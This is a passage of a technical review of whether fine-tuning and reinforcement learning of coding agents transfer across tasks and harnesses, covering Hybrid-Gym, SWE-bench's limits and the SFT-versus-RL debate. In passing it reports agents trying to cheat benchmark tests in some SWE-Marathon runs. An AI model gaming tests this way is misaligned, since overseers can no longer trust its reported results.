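| BigCodeBench-Hard, first version | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, second version | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, inputs | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, outputs | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

RL on one task did not lower the model's scores on these tests, and its CRUXEval scores rose by 11 and 14 points. Its 3.7-point gain on HumanEval+ is only six problems and could be chance. The SFT model gained almost as much on CRUXEval but lost three to five points on the other tests. Both models had learned to reason at length before answering, which may explain why both improved at tracing code.

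This contradicts any general claim that training on GitHub issues cannot transfer. But two successful cases are not enough to credit RL. The Llama model is more than twice as large as any model in the Django study, and DeepSWE-Preview started from a different base model than the other six.

### What a higher SWE-bench score means

The Django results are part of a broader argument about benchmarks. To solve a SWE-bench problem, a model must search a repository, understand the issue, use tools, write a change and submit it in the right form. A higher score does not show which of these skills improved. Yet papers on tuned agents often report SWE-bench alone, and readers take the score as a measure of general coding ability. Shibaev and colleagues use the term "meaning gap" for the difference between what the benchmark measures and what people claim from it.

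Their example is Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose developers reported results on eight coding benchmarks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and described the model's performance in coding and agentic tasks as exceptional. An independent blog then cited the model's SWE-bench score as evidence that Chinese models were winning.

Wei and colleagues provide figures that show how much of a SWE-bench gain can come from format. They gave each model the files that needed changing and asked for one edit:

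| Model | Edits in the correct format | Issues fixed | Fixed, as a share of correctly formatted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, majority vote of 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| After SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| After RL | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, does not rise with training. Much of the 29-point gain from RL could therefore come from learning to write edits that the software can apply. The original model may have got the format right mainly on easier issues, which would bias the comparison somewhat in its favor. A similar effect probably helped the smaller Qwen models. Zhu and colleagues report that the untuned 7B model submitted an empty change on 45.8% of SWE-bench problems. For the 32B model the figure was only 9.5%, so empty changes explain much less of its gain.

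Rankings can also change between tasks. Qwen3-32B scores 16 points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench, but almost 17 points lower on completing Django methods. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it comes from one pair of models. They accept that benchmarks track large differences in ability. GPT-5, for instance, beat the older GPT-4.1 on all three Django tasks. They are concerned about models that have close scores or were tuned for the benchmark, and recommend testing these on several kinds of task.

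Not every developer makes the broader claim. Wang, in *Introducing OpenHands LM 32B*, warned that the model might work best on GitHub issues and less well on more varied software engineering tasks. The Django results support this warning. Researchers moved on from HumanEval when its limits became clear, which may suggest that the field corrects itself, but Shibaev and colleagues argue that it does so slowly. SWE-bench was still the most popular benchmark of its kind two years after concerns about leaked solutions and poor tests appeared in 2024.

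### Memorized training data as a possible cause

Overfitting to a format explains some of the failures, but not why the models that followed instructions also failed to improve. One proposed cause is a "memorization barrier", which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*. They argue that because the base model has already memorized much of the tuning data, training starts from a state that is hard to leave, and the model learns little that it can apply to new problems.

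The memorization measure is the average negative log probability of the 20% of tokens in each training example to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A low average means that even the hardest tokens were easy to predict. On two code datasets, the base models' averages overlapped heavily with those of models already tuned on the data. The averages were much higher for a set of invented author biographies, which could not have been in any model's pretraining data.

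This is weak evidence of memorization. Code is more repetitive than prose, so a model might predict code it has never seen more easily than facts about invented people. Newly written code would have been a better comparison.

More direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who removed the 10% of examples that a DeepSeek-Coder model seemed to have memorized most. Tuning on the rest gave a substantially higher pass@1 on problems in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. For CodeLlama, removing about 20% worked best. But the removed examples may have been the easiest and most repetitive ones, so dropping them could help even if there is no barrier to transfer.

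Their remedy is an added penalty during training that limits how much detail about each example the model's internal representations keep. These are the results for the DeepSeek model on Verilog problems written by people:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | Problems with all ten attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 44.2 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary tuning | 42.6 | 57.8 | 27.6 |
| Tuning with the penalty | 52.0 | 55.8 | 48.1 |

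The penalty raised pass@1 by nine points but slightly lowered pass@10, so the model became more consistent without solving a wider range of problems. Some of the paper's other figures cannot be right. For CodeLlama, pass@10 is lower than pass@5, which is impossible when both are computed from the same attempts.

Wang and colleagues tested models only on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they did not measure transfer between tasks. Memorization could still affect the Django results, because Django's code is old, public and probably familiar to every model in the study. But the models tuned on Django gained 5 to 23 points on methods they had not trained on, so memorization did not stop them from learning the task. Memorization also would not explain why the 7B model scored 33 points lower on writing after it was tuned on completion.

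## Hybrid-Gym and training tasks chosen to transfer

Tuning on GitHub issues seems to do little for other coding work, so a developer might look for training tasks that help more widely. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed four such tasks for coding agents and tested the tuned models on three kinds of work left out of training. Their 32B model's solve rate rose from 7.0% to 32.4% on issue resolution, from 9.0% to 16.9% on test writing, and from 8.3% to 13.5% on library building. This is the strongest evidence so far that supervised fine-tuning of coding agents transfers to unseen tasks.

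Before tuning, the models often repeated the same command or submitted no change, so part of the gain may come from handling the harness better rather than from programming better.

### Breaking an agent's work into steps

Xie and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of real requests to coding agents ask for something other than resolving an issue. To see what different requests have in common, they collected 200 successful trajectories for each of the three test tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced these in OpenHands, a widely used open harness. Another model, o3-mini, then sorted every action into one of five types. The table shows the percentage of actions of each type, with the range across the four training tasks in the last column:

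| Type of action | Issue resolution (SWE-bench) | Test writing (SWT-Bench) | Library building (Commit-0) | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 6.0 | 11.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 9.3 |
| Exploring the repository | 49.1 | 40.3 | 27.3 | 44.6 to 77.9 |
| Running existing code | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Writing the solution | 12.7 | 16.2 | 53.8 | 17.4 to 45.3 |
| Checking the solution | 27.6 | 25.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 to 9.0 |

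In SWT-Bench, the agent reads an issue and writes a test that exposes the bug. In Commit-0, it rebuilds a whole library from scratch. Exploration takes the largest share of actions in the two tasks based on issues, but more than half the actions in Commit-0 go into writing code. Xie and colleagues still describe all three tasks as similar, with exploration as the largest part of each.

Reasoning, exploring and writing make up at least two thirds of the actions in every test task, and an agent can practise them without being able to run the project. This matters for cost, because installing a project and its dependencies is the slow part of making training data for agents. The researchers therefore set four requirements for a training task:

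| Requirement | A task that fails it |
|---|---|
| The agent must change files in the repository, as in the test tasks | Describing a repair in a message |
| It must search the repository | Solving a short problem in a single file |
| It must make real decisions | Replacing a given string at a given place |
| The task must be cheap to set up | Any task that needs the whole project installed |

Four tasks met all of these:

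| Training task | What the agent does | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Function localization | Finds the function that fits a description and documents it | 1,438 |
| Issue localization | Finds the code that an issue concerns and leaves a comment with a repair plan | 1,978 |
| Dependency search | Finds everything in the repository that a given function calls and marks each item with a comment | 502 |
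| Function generation | Rewrites a function whose body is missing | 552 |

The trajectories come from 762 repositories. Each task cost an average of 0.07 cents to set up, compared with 2.32 cents for SWE-smith, a dataset of issue-resolution trajectories. Neither figure includes the cost of running the stronger model that solves the tasks.

### Function localization from prompt to grade

To create a function localization task, Xie and colleagues pick a function from an open-source Python project and have GPT-4o-mini describe what it does without giving its name or location. An invented example is "Adds up the cost of an order after discounts and rejects negative quantities." They then delete the function's docstring, the short description at the top of its code.

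The agent gets this description and a copy of the repository, which contains 2,925 functions on average. The prompt tells it to search for candidates, read the code, check that the function matches, write a docstring and review the result. In this example, the agent might search for "discount", open several files, rule out a similar function that handles refunds, and then add the second line here:

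```
def order_total(items, discounts):
    """Return the total cost of an order after discounts."""
    ...
```

A script compares the repository before and after the agent's edits. The agent succeeds if it edited the right function and changed nothing except docstrings and comments. The script does not check whether the docstring is accurate.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, attempted about 2,300 of these tasks, and the researchers kept the 1,438 successful trajectories for training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found and documented the right function in 40% of a sample of 20 to 30 tasks, and the 7B version did so in none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 70%.

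### Results on the three test tasks

The table compares Qwen2.5-Coder-32B tuned on Hybrid-Gym with the same model tuned on other datasets. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith contain only issue resolution, so their scores on the other two tasks measure transfer. SWE-Play, a dataset by Zhu and colleagues, covers all three tasks. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Tuning data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
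|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Play | 704 | 31.2 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| Hybrid-Gym and SWE-Play | 5,174 | 33.6 | 21.0 | 15.5 |

Hybrid-Gym closed 105% of the gap to in-domain training on SWE-Play for issue resolution, 110% for test writing and 91% for library building. But SWE-Play is a weak baseline because it has only 213 trajectories for issue resolution, 183 for test writing and 28 for library building, plus 280 in which an agent builds parts of invented software projects. Hybrid-Gym has six times as many trajectories in total. Larger in-domain datasets exist for issue resolution, and Hybrid-Gym closed 77% of the gap to SWE-smith's 40.2%.

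Some test tasks are also closer to the training data than others. Issue localization, which supplies 44% of the trajectories, is the first half of issue resolution. Function generation resembles small-scale library building. No training task requires writing a test, so test writing provides the best evidence of transfer.

That result is also statistically significant. The model solved 39 of the 433 problems before tuning and 73 after, a gain of 7.9 points, while an unpaired comparison requires about 4.5 points for significance. The gain also exceeds six points, the largest spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of one agent. Hybrid-Gym's lead over SWE-Play on this test is only three problems, which is no evidence that it is better.

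The library-building result is much less certain. Zhu and colleagues tested the same base model and models tuned on the same four earlier datasets, and all five scored 1.7 to 4.9 points lower than Xie and colleagues reported. The SWE-smith model, for example, scored 7.5% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 12.4% in Xie and colleagues'. Differences in how the two teams ran the benchmark can therefore change scores almost as much as tuning on Hybrid-Gym, which added 5.1 points.

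### Training on issues alone

Tuning on SWE-Gym reduced the number of test-writing problems solved from 39 to 12, and tuning on R2E-Gym reduced it to 19. Both falls are too large to be due to chance. The model tuned on SWE-smith solved 46, a small rise that could be due to chance.

The two harmful datasets come from few repositories. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws its trajectories from 11 Python repositories, and *R2E-Gym* (2025) draws on 10. SWE-smith covers 128, which may explain why it did no harm, although the datasets also differ in size and in the models that produced the trajectories.

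Zhu and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting to a narrow set of tasks. For example, an agent trained only to fix bugs may try to fix a bug when asked to write a test that reveals it. The 7B models did not show the same decline, but the untuned 7B model solved only one of the 433 problems, so its score had almost no room to fall.

SWE-Play also provides some evidence that other tasks can help with issue resolution. Zhu and colleagues tuned the 7B model on different parts of their data:

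| Tuning data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Issue resolution | 213 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| General project work | 280 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| Issue resolution and general work | 493 | 11.0 | – |
| All of the above, plus test writing and library building | 704 | 17.0 | 4.5 |

Adding 280 general trajectories to the issue data did not change the SWE-bench score, but adding 211 trajectories for test writing and library building raised it by six points, so the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Practice in writing tests may help an agent fix bugs because the agent has to reproduce a bug to be sure that a repair works.

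### Five hundred examples of one task

Hybrid-Gym's size makes it hard to compare with smaller datasets, so Xie and colleagues also tuned the 7B model on 500 trajectories from each training task separately. SWE-Gym's 491 trajectories serve as the in-domain comparison for issue resolution:

| Tuning data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
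| Issue resolution (491) | 10.6 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| Function localization (500) | 12.8 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Issue localization (500) | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| Dependency search (500) | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Function generation (500) | 7.8 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| All of Hybrid-Gym (4,470) | 15.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

Training on function localization worked about as well on SWE-bench as training on issue resolution itself, which is surprising because the agent never repairs anything in the localization task. The agent trained on localization solved 11 more of the 500 problems, but that difference could be chance.

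The comparison also favours Hybrid-Gym in some ways. Its trajectories come from many more repositories than SWE-Gym's, and from newer models than the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for SWE-Gym. Xie and colleagues also searched over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes for their 7B models. Any of these could add a couple of points.

### Seven changes to the training data

To find out what causes the transfer, Xie and colleagues changed one feature of the training data at a time and measured the effect on 50 SWE-bench problems that DeepSeek-V3 could solve. With so few problems, two scores near 50% would have to differ by about 20 points in an unpaired comparison to be distinguishable from noise. The experiments did not cover test writing or library building.

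The researchers deleted the steps that wrote the docstring from function localization trajectories and put the text in the agent's final message instead. After training on the edited trajectories, the model's SWE-bench score collapsed, although they still contained all the searching and reading. Practice in exploring a repository is evidently not enough by itself. However, the edited trajectories also taught the model to finish without changing a file, which guarantees failure on SWE-bench. The collapse may therefore reflect this habit more than a missing skill.

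**Single-file problems.** The model was trained on LiveCodeBench problems placed in a dummy repository, with the same harness and tools as the other tasks. This hardly helped on SWE-bench, and worked less well than training the model to document a given function in a real repository. So knowing how to call the tools is not enough either, and the model seems to need practice navigating existing code.

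Models trained to rename a function scored lowest on SWE-bench, those trained to document a given function scored higher, and those trained to find a function and document it scored highest. Models trained on the harder tasks were also more likely to submit a change at all. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the greater reasoning that the harder tasks require, but those tasks also involve more searching, and the experiment does not separate the two.

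Training on the longest quarter of the trajectories worked much better than training on the shortest quarter, but length itself may not be the reason. Issue localization trajectories average 52 steps, while those for the other three tasks average 27 to 29, so the longest quarter probably consists mainly of issue localization, the task most like SWE-bench. Long trajectories also contain more text to learn from.

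On issue localization, training on successful trajectories from two teacher models, Claude and Qwen3-235B, improved the model, while training on successful trajectories from o3-mini made it worse. The o3-mini trajectories often had the reasoning in one turn and the tool call in the next. After training on them, the model produced turns containing only reasoning and never called a tool. When the researchers merged each reasoning turn with the tool call that followed, the same trajectories transferred well.

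The correctness of a training trajectory may matter less than the skills it demonstrates. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on trajectories that they had not checked with tests. They had a model change a repository, describe the change, and then try to reproduce it from the description. They filtered the results by comparing the two versions line by line, and found that the strictness of the filter had little effect on SWE-bench scores. In their view, a trajectory can teach skills such as navigating a codebase even if the final change is wrong. This fits Hybrid-Gym's success with tasks that don't require a repair.

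**More repositories.** With the number of function localization trajectories fixed at 500, taking one from each of 500 repositories worked better than taking all of them from seven. This agrees with the string-rewriting experiments, in which more rules helped more than more examples of each rule. (The paper's main function localization data come from a pool of only 358 repositories, so this experiment must have drawn on others as well.)

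Drawing all 500 training trajectories from the 12 repositories in SWE-bench did not improve the score. If Hybrid-Gym worked by teaching facts about particular projects, this should have been the best training set. Larger amounts of data may give a different result. Shen and colleagues found that, on Django problems, an agent tuned on 8,000 Django trajectories matched the larger model that had generated its training data, while an agent tuned only on other repositories fell short even with twice as many trajectories. Knowledge of a repository can evidently help, but 500 docstring exercises are too few, or too shallow, to supply it.

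### How much of the gain is learning to use the harness

The main objection to these results is that the untuned models were such poor agents that almost any agent training would have helped them. Pan and colleagues found that, in OpenHands, the untuned 32B model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified problems, and the untuned 7B model did so on 39.6%. Training on Hybrid-Gym reduced these rates to about 2%.

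For the 32B model, loops cannot explain most of the improvement. Even if the untuned model solved none of the problems on which it looped, solving them as often as the others would have raised its score to only about 10%. Adjusting for its empty changes as well gives at most 11.5%, far below the 32.4% it reached after tuning. The same calculation gives at most 12.3% for the 7B model, which submitted far more empty changes. That is close to the 15.0% it reached after tuning, so loops and empty changes could explain nearly all of its gain.

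The share of problems on which the agent edited the right file gives another view:

| Model | Edited the right file | Solved | Solved, as a share of right-file edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, untuned | 45.6% | 7.0% | 15% |
| 32B, Hybrid-Gym | 75.4% | 32.4% | 43% |
| 7B, untuned | 4.4% | 1.8% | 41% |
| 7B, Hybrid-Gym | 62.4% | 15.0% | 24% |

After tuning, the 32B model edited the right file more often, and far more of those edits were working repairs. The 7B model's gain came entirely from reaching the right file more often, although its untuned figure of 41% is based on only 22 edits.

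The choice of harness can matter as much as tuning. Pan and colleagues also ran the untuned models in MoatlessTools, a harness that takes the model through fixed stages such as finding the code and then editing it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems, the untuned 32B model solved 19.0% in MoatlessTools and 3.0% in OpenHands. Tuning on SWE-Gym raised its OpenHands score to 15.3%, so changing the harness helped more than tuning did. When the researchers then trained the 32B model on its own successful attempts in MoatlessTools, its score rose by less than a point.

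The content of Hybrid-Gym supports the same conclusion. In three of its four tasks, which supply 88% of the trajectories, the agent writes only comments and docstrings, so those trajectories can hardly have taught the model to write better code. More likely, they taught it to search a repository, understand what it finds and make an edit, and its ability to write the repair came from pretraining. Finding the relevant code in an unfamiliar project is still a programming skill, and it is useful beyond any one harness.

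Training on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym made models worse at writing tests, which is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that an agent only needs to learn to operate the harness. Both datasets come from OpenHands or a harness built on it, and both improved issue resolution, so the models had learned to operate the harness. If that were all they needed, they should have improved at test writing too.

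### Tests that would separate the two

Running the tuned and untuned models in harnesses that neither has trained in would show how much of the gain depends on one set of tools. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, did this for other agents on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the models had been tuned on trajectories from OpenHands:

| Harness | Qwen3-32B, untuned | Same model tuned as SWE-Lego | Qwen3-30B-A3B, untuned | Same model tuned as Nebius-SWE-Rebench |
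|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 52.6 | 25.2 | 49.7 |
| Claude Code | 23.2 | 44.2 | 26.8 | 46.0 |
| OpenCode | 18.4 | 8.4 | 27.6 | 35.8 |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0 | 37.6 | 14.0 | 20.4 |

Both tuned models did worse outside OpenHands, as Thangarajah and colleagues emphasize, but they still beat their base models in five of six comparisons in unfamiliar harnesses, often by a wide margin. SWE-Lego gained almost 30 points in mini-swe-agent, which accepts only shell commands and has no special editing tool, so habits specific to OpenHands cannot explain that gain. The one loss was SWE-Lego's in OpenCode, which could not parse the format of the model's tool calls.

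Gains carried over less well when the same researchers tuned another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 576 successful problem-solving sessions in Claude Code. It improved by 10.0 points in Claude Code, but by only 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, and the last two gains could be due to chance. All these tests used issue resolution, so they show transfer between harnesses, not between tasks. Running Hybrid-Gym's models on test writing in an unfamiliar harness would measure both kinds of transfer at once.

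Another test would run Hybrid-Gym's models without a harness, as *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* did with models tuned on R2E-Gym and SWE-smith data. If a Hybrid-Gym model repaired more functions than its base model when both were given the right file, better searching and tool use could not explain the improvement.

Researchers could also run a training control by tuning the same base model, in the same harness, on equally long tasks that require searching and editing but no understanding of code, such as correcting facts across a large collection of manuals. Any improvement in writing tests after that training would have to come from general agent skills, and the additional gain from Hybrid-Gym would be a fair estimate of what the model learned about code.

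## Reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks, tested on six benchmarks

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) started from a much stronger agent than the untuned models in Hybrid-Gym. Kimi K2.7 Code, an open, already instruction-tuned model with a trillion parameters, solved 60% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro before this training. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks, it scored 5 to 20 points higher on each of the six benchmarks tested.

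The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data and so has a commercial interest in the result. They give good evidence that the trained model is better than the one they started from. Their evidence that RL in particular caused the transfer is weaker, because they trained only one model and did not try SFT on the same tasks.

### The tasks and the reward

In the 1,000 repository tasks, the model gets a real code repository and an expert's request for a change. Hidden tests check the requested behaviour, and other tests check that existing behaviour still works. In the 700 terminal tasks, the model must produce something in a command-line environment, and hidden checks inspect the result.

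The model attempted each task eight times, in a simple loop that accepted only shell commands. The reward for an attempt was the share of requested checks it passed, or zero if it broke any existing behaviour. Terminal tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward was the share of checks passed.

To decide which attempts to make more likely, RL gives each one an advantage: its reward minus the average for that task, divided by the standard deviation. Here is an invented example with four attempts:

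| Attempt | Requested checks passed | Existing tests broken | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 12 | 0 of 100 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| B | 6 of 12 | 0 of 100 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| C | 9 of 12 | 0 of 100 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| D | 12 of 12 | 1 of 100 | 0 | −1.34 |

Attempt D did everything requested but gets the lowest score because it broke something else. With an all-or-nothing reward, all four attempts would score zero and the model would learn nothing from this task. Identical scores are common on hard tasks. If eight attempts each have a 5% chance of success, all eight get the same result 66% of the time.

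This kind of training seems better suited to teaching habits than facts. The model never sees a correct solution or a stronger model's work. It gets only one number, the reward, for each of about 13,800 attempts, which is very little information for learning how a particular library works. But a habit that helps on many tasks, such as rereading the request before finishing, can raise the reward repeatedly. Because the tests for the requested behaviour are hidden, writing good tests of its own can also help the model earn a higher reward.

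### Six benchmarks at different distances from training

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Benchmark | Main difference from training | Before | After | Tasks solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | New problems, same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | 439 → 474 of 731 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0% | 43.4% | 35 → 49 of 113 | 0.055 |
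| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Unfamiliar harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 60 → 73 of 89 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% | 1 of 74 → 8 of 66 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | As Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0 → 5 of 66 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Work lasting hours, unfamiliar harness | 5.0% | 25.0% | 1 → 5 of 20 | 0.089 |

The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview, the model in the Django study. Terminal-Bench 4 is Terminal-Bench 3 with eight tasks removed and 19 corrected, so the two are not independent tests. On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained model's runs failed because of the harness, and Mehta and colleagues left them out of the score. Counting them as failures lowers it to 10.8%.

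The researchers checked the training tasks against all six benchmarks and found no overlap, and they had collected the tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon came out. However, all six benchmarks consist of repository or terminal work, as the training data do, and four of them ran in mini-swe-agent, the harness that the training loop imitates. The results therefore mainly show transfer to new datasets of similar tasks, which is a smaller change than Hybrid-Gym's transfer to writing tests.

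SWE-Marathon is furthest from the training data. Its tasks ask for complete systems, such as a working copy of an existing product, and *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that attempts use 27.2 million tokens on average. The trained model worked in Claude Code, a harness it had not used in training. It solved five of the 20 tasks instead of one, which is promising, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Agents also tried to cheat the tests in 13.8% of the benchmark developers' own runs, so it is worth checking how the model solved its five tasks.

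### Whether the gains could be chance

No single gain in the table would remain significant after a standard correction for making six comparisons. The case rests on combining them. Mehta and colleagues used a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two models within each benchmark and then pools the differences. They counted Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 only once, through version 4:

| Benchmarks included | p-value |
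|---|---|
| All five independent sets of tasks | 0.0007 |
| Three sets released after the training data | 0.004 |
| Three sets with base scores from the researchers' own runs | 0.02 |

The pooled gain across the five sets is 7.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 11.0. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for about 72% of the weight because it has far more tasks than the others.

The last row matters because the base scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards, and another team's set-up can change a score. When the researchers ran the base model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5%, 4.5 points below the public score, so using the public score understates their gain. They did not run the base model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but two outside evaluators got nearly the same base score, 67.4% and 67.0%, which makes a large error less likely.

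None of these tests covers randomness in training, because the researchers did only one training run.

### What changed in the model's work

To find out how the trained model solved more tasks, the researchers read pairs of trajectories in which the base model failed a task and the trained model solved it. They found four recurring faults in the base model's work:

| Fault | What the base model did | What the trained model did |
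|---|---|---|
| Dropping a requirement | Built nearly all of a feature with 20 requirements, but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests | Put them where the request specified and passed all 137 |
| Testing too narrowly | Made default parameter values work only for unnamed functions, and tested only those | Began with the named function in the request, then tried other forms |
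| Breaking existing behaviour | Stopped a website's layout from shifting partly by deleting two components | Noted what had to stay, and kept both components |
| Relying on an unchecked assumption | Treated a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional, and tested the program on data built the same way | Constructed a problem with a known exact answer, and found a fault before submitting |

The base model's median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour, so it could already use its tools and write most of the code. After training, the median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. These results fit the researchers' conclusion that the model mainly learned to finish its work properly.

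The pairs do not show how much rarer each fault became, because the researchers chose tasks that only the trained model solved. On those tasks, the trained model must have avoided whatever made the base model fail. Reading the tasks that only the base model solved would show whether training also introduced new faults. The penalty for breaking existing behaviour probably explains little of the gain on DeepSWE, because 84% of the base model's failed runs there broke nothing.

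### Office tasks that improved coding

If RL teaches working habits, training on other kinds of work should also improve coding. The same group tested this in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, such as working with spreadsheets, calendars and web searches, with no software engineering. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

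The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to only two or three tasks, but the SWE-Bench Pro gain is statistically clear. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report that the trained model solved 77 problems that the base model had failed. Since the total rose by 42, the trained model must have failed about 35 that the base model had solved. The gain is 5.8 points, and these counts give it a standard error of 1.4 points.

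The model also worked on code differently after training. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs, up from 37.5%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. In one example, an old test contradicted the new request. The base model changed its correct code to satisfy the test, while the trained model identified the test as out of date.

This experiment is better evidence of transfer between kinds of work than the one with 1,700 coding tasks, but weaker evidence about RL. The untrained model solved so few office tasks that the researchers first tuned it on 3,000 successful trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6. The improvement in coding could have come from that supervised stage, from RL or from both. Some office tasks also used a command line, so the model had practised one of the tools it needed for coding. Ritchie and colleagues did not train a model on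 an equal amount of software engineering data, so we can't tell how the office tasks compare with in-domain training. Performance fell in the second and third passes over the same tasks.

### The case that RL generalizes better

Several researchers believe that RL transfers better than SFT in general. The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used two tasks unrelated to code. One is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The researchers trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on a version in which the jack, queen and king all count as 10, then tested it with values of 11, 12 and 13. The other is navigation, with compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "right" in the test. These are the results for the text versions:

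| Test with a changed rule | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, steps correct | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The fall to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept answering with compass directions, not because it forgot how to navigate. The model tuned on completing Django methods kept returning fragments in much the same way. Every model in the comparison had some initial SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to make the output format stable enough for RL.

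Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone and tested it on code. On LiveCodeBench, the base model scored 29.7%, two supervised versions scored 21.9% and 23.5%, and the RL version scored 40.6%. The supervised versions also became 27 points worse at following exact instructions, so badly formatted answers may explain some of the drop in their code scores.

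Their explanation is that RL changes a model less than SFT does. SFT also teaches the model someone else's wording and habits, which may have nothing to do with solving the problem, whereas RL keeps its outputs closer to what it would have written before training. Huan and colleagues measured smaller changes in the RL model's word probabilities and internal representations than in the SFT model's.

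A model that stays close to its starting point may not have learned much that is new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the pass@1 gain from reinforcement learning (RL) comes from making the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model if training follows a curriculum.

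The Surge AI experiment cannot settle this disagreement because its benchmark scores come from one attempt per task, and it has no pass@100 scores for comparison. The many near-misses on DeepSWE suggest that greater reliability explains at least part of the improvement.

### Replies in defence of supervised fine-tuning

Several replies blame how researchers trained the supervised models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used no long reasoning in their training examples and that Huan and colleagues trained for a relatively short time. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* found that varied prompts help a model cope with unfamiliar wording, and concludes that ordinary SFT can match or beat RL if the data are suitable.

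RL often uses more data too, because it trains on many attempts per problem while SFT usually gets one correct answer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL and SFT on the same mathematics problems and tested them on general reasoning. SFT on one answer per problem did worse than RL, but SFT on as many answers as RL had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, did about as well.

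SFT even beat RL when 90% of those answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model. This supports SFT as a way to train on good data, but RL was needed first to produce most of that data. The experiment also did not test code. A comparable test for Surge AI's data would be to fine-tune Kimi K2.7 Code on its own successful attempts at the 1,700 tasks. If the model improved as much on the six benchmarks as it did with RL, the gains would be due to the tasks, and RL would not be essential.

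### Comparisons on coding agents

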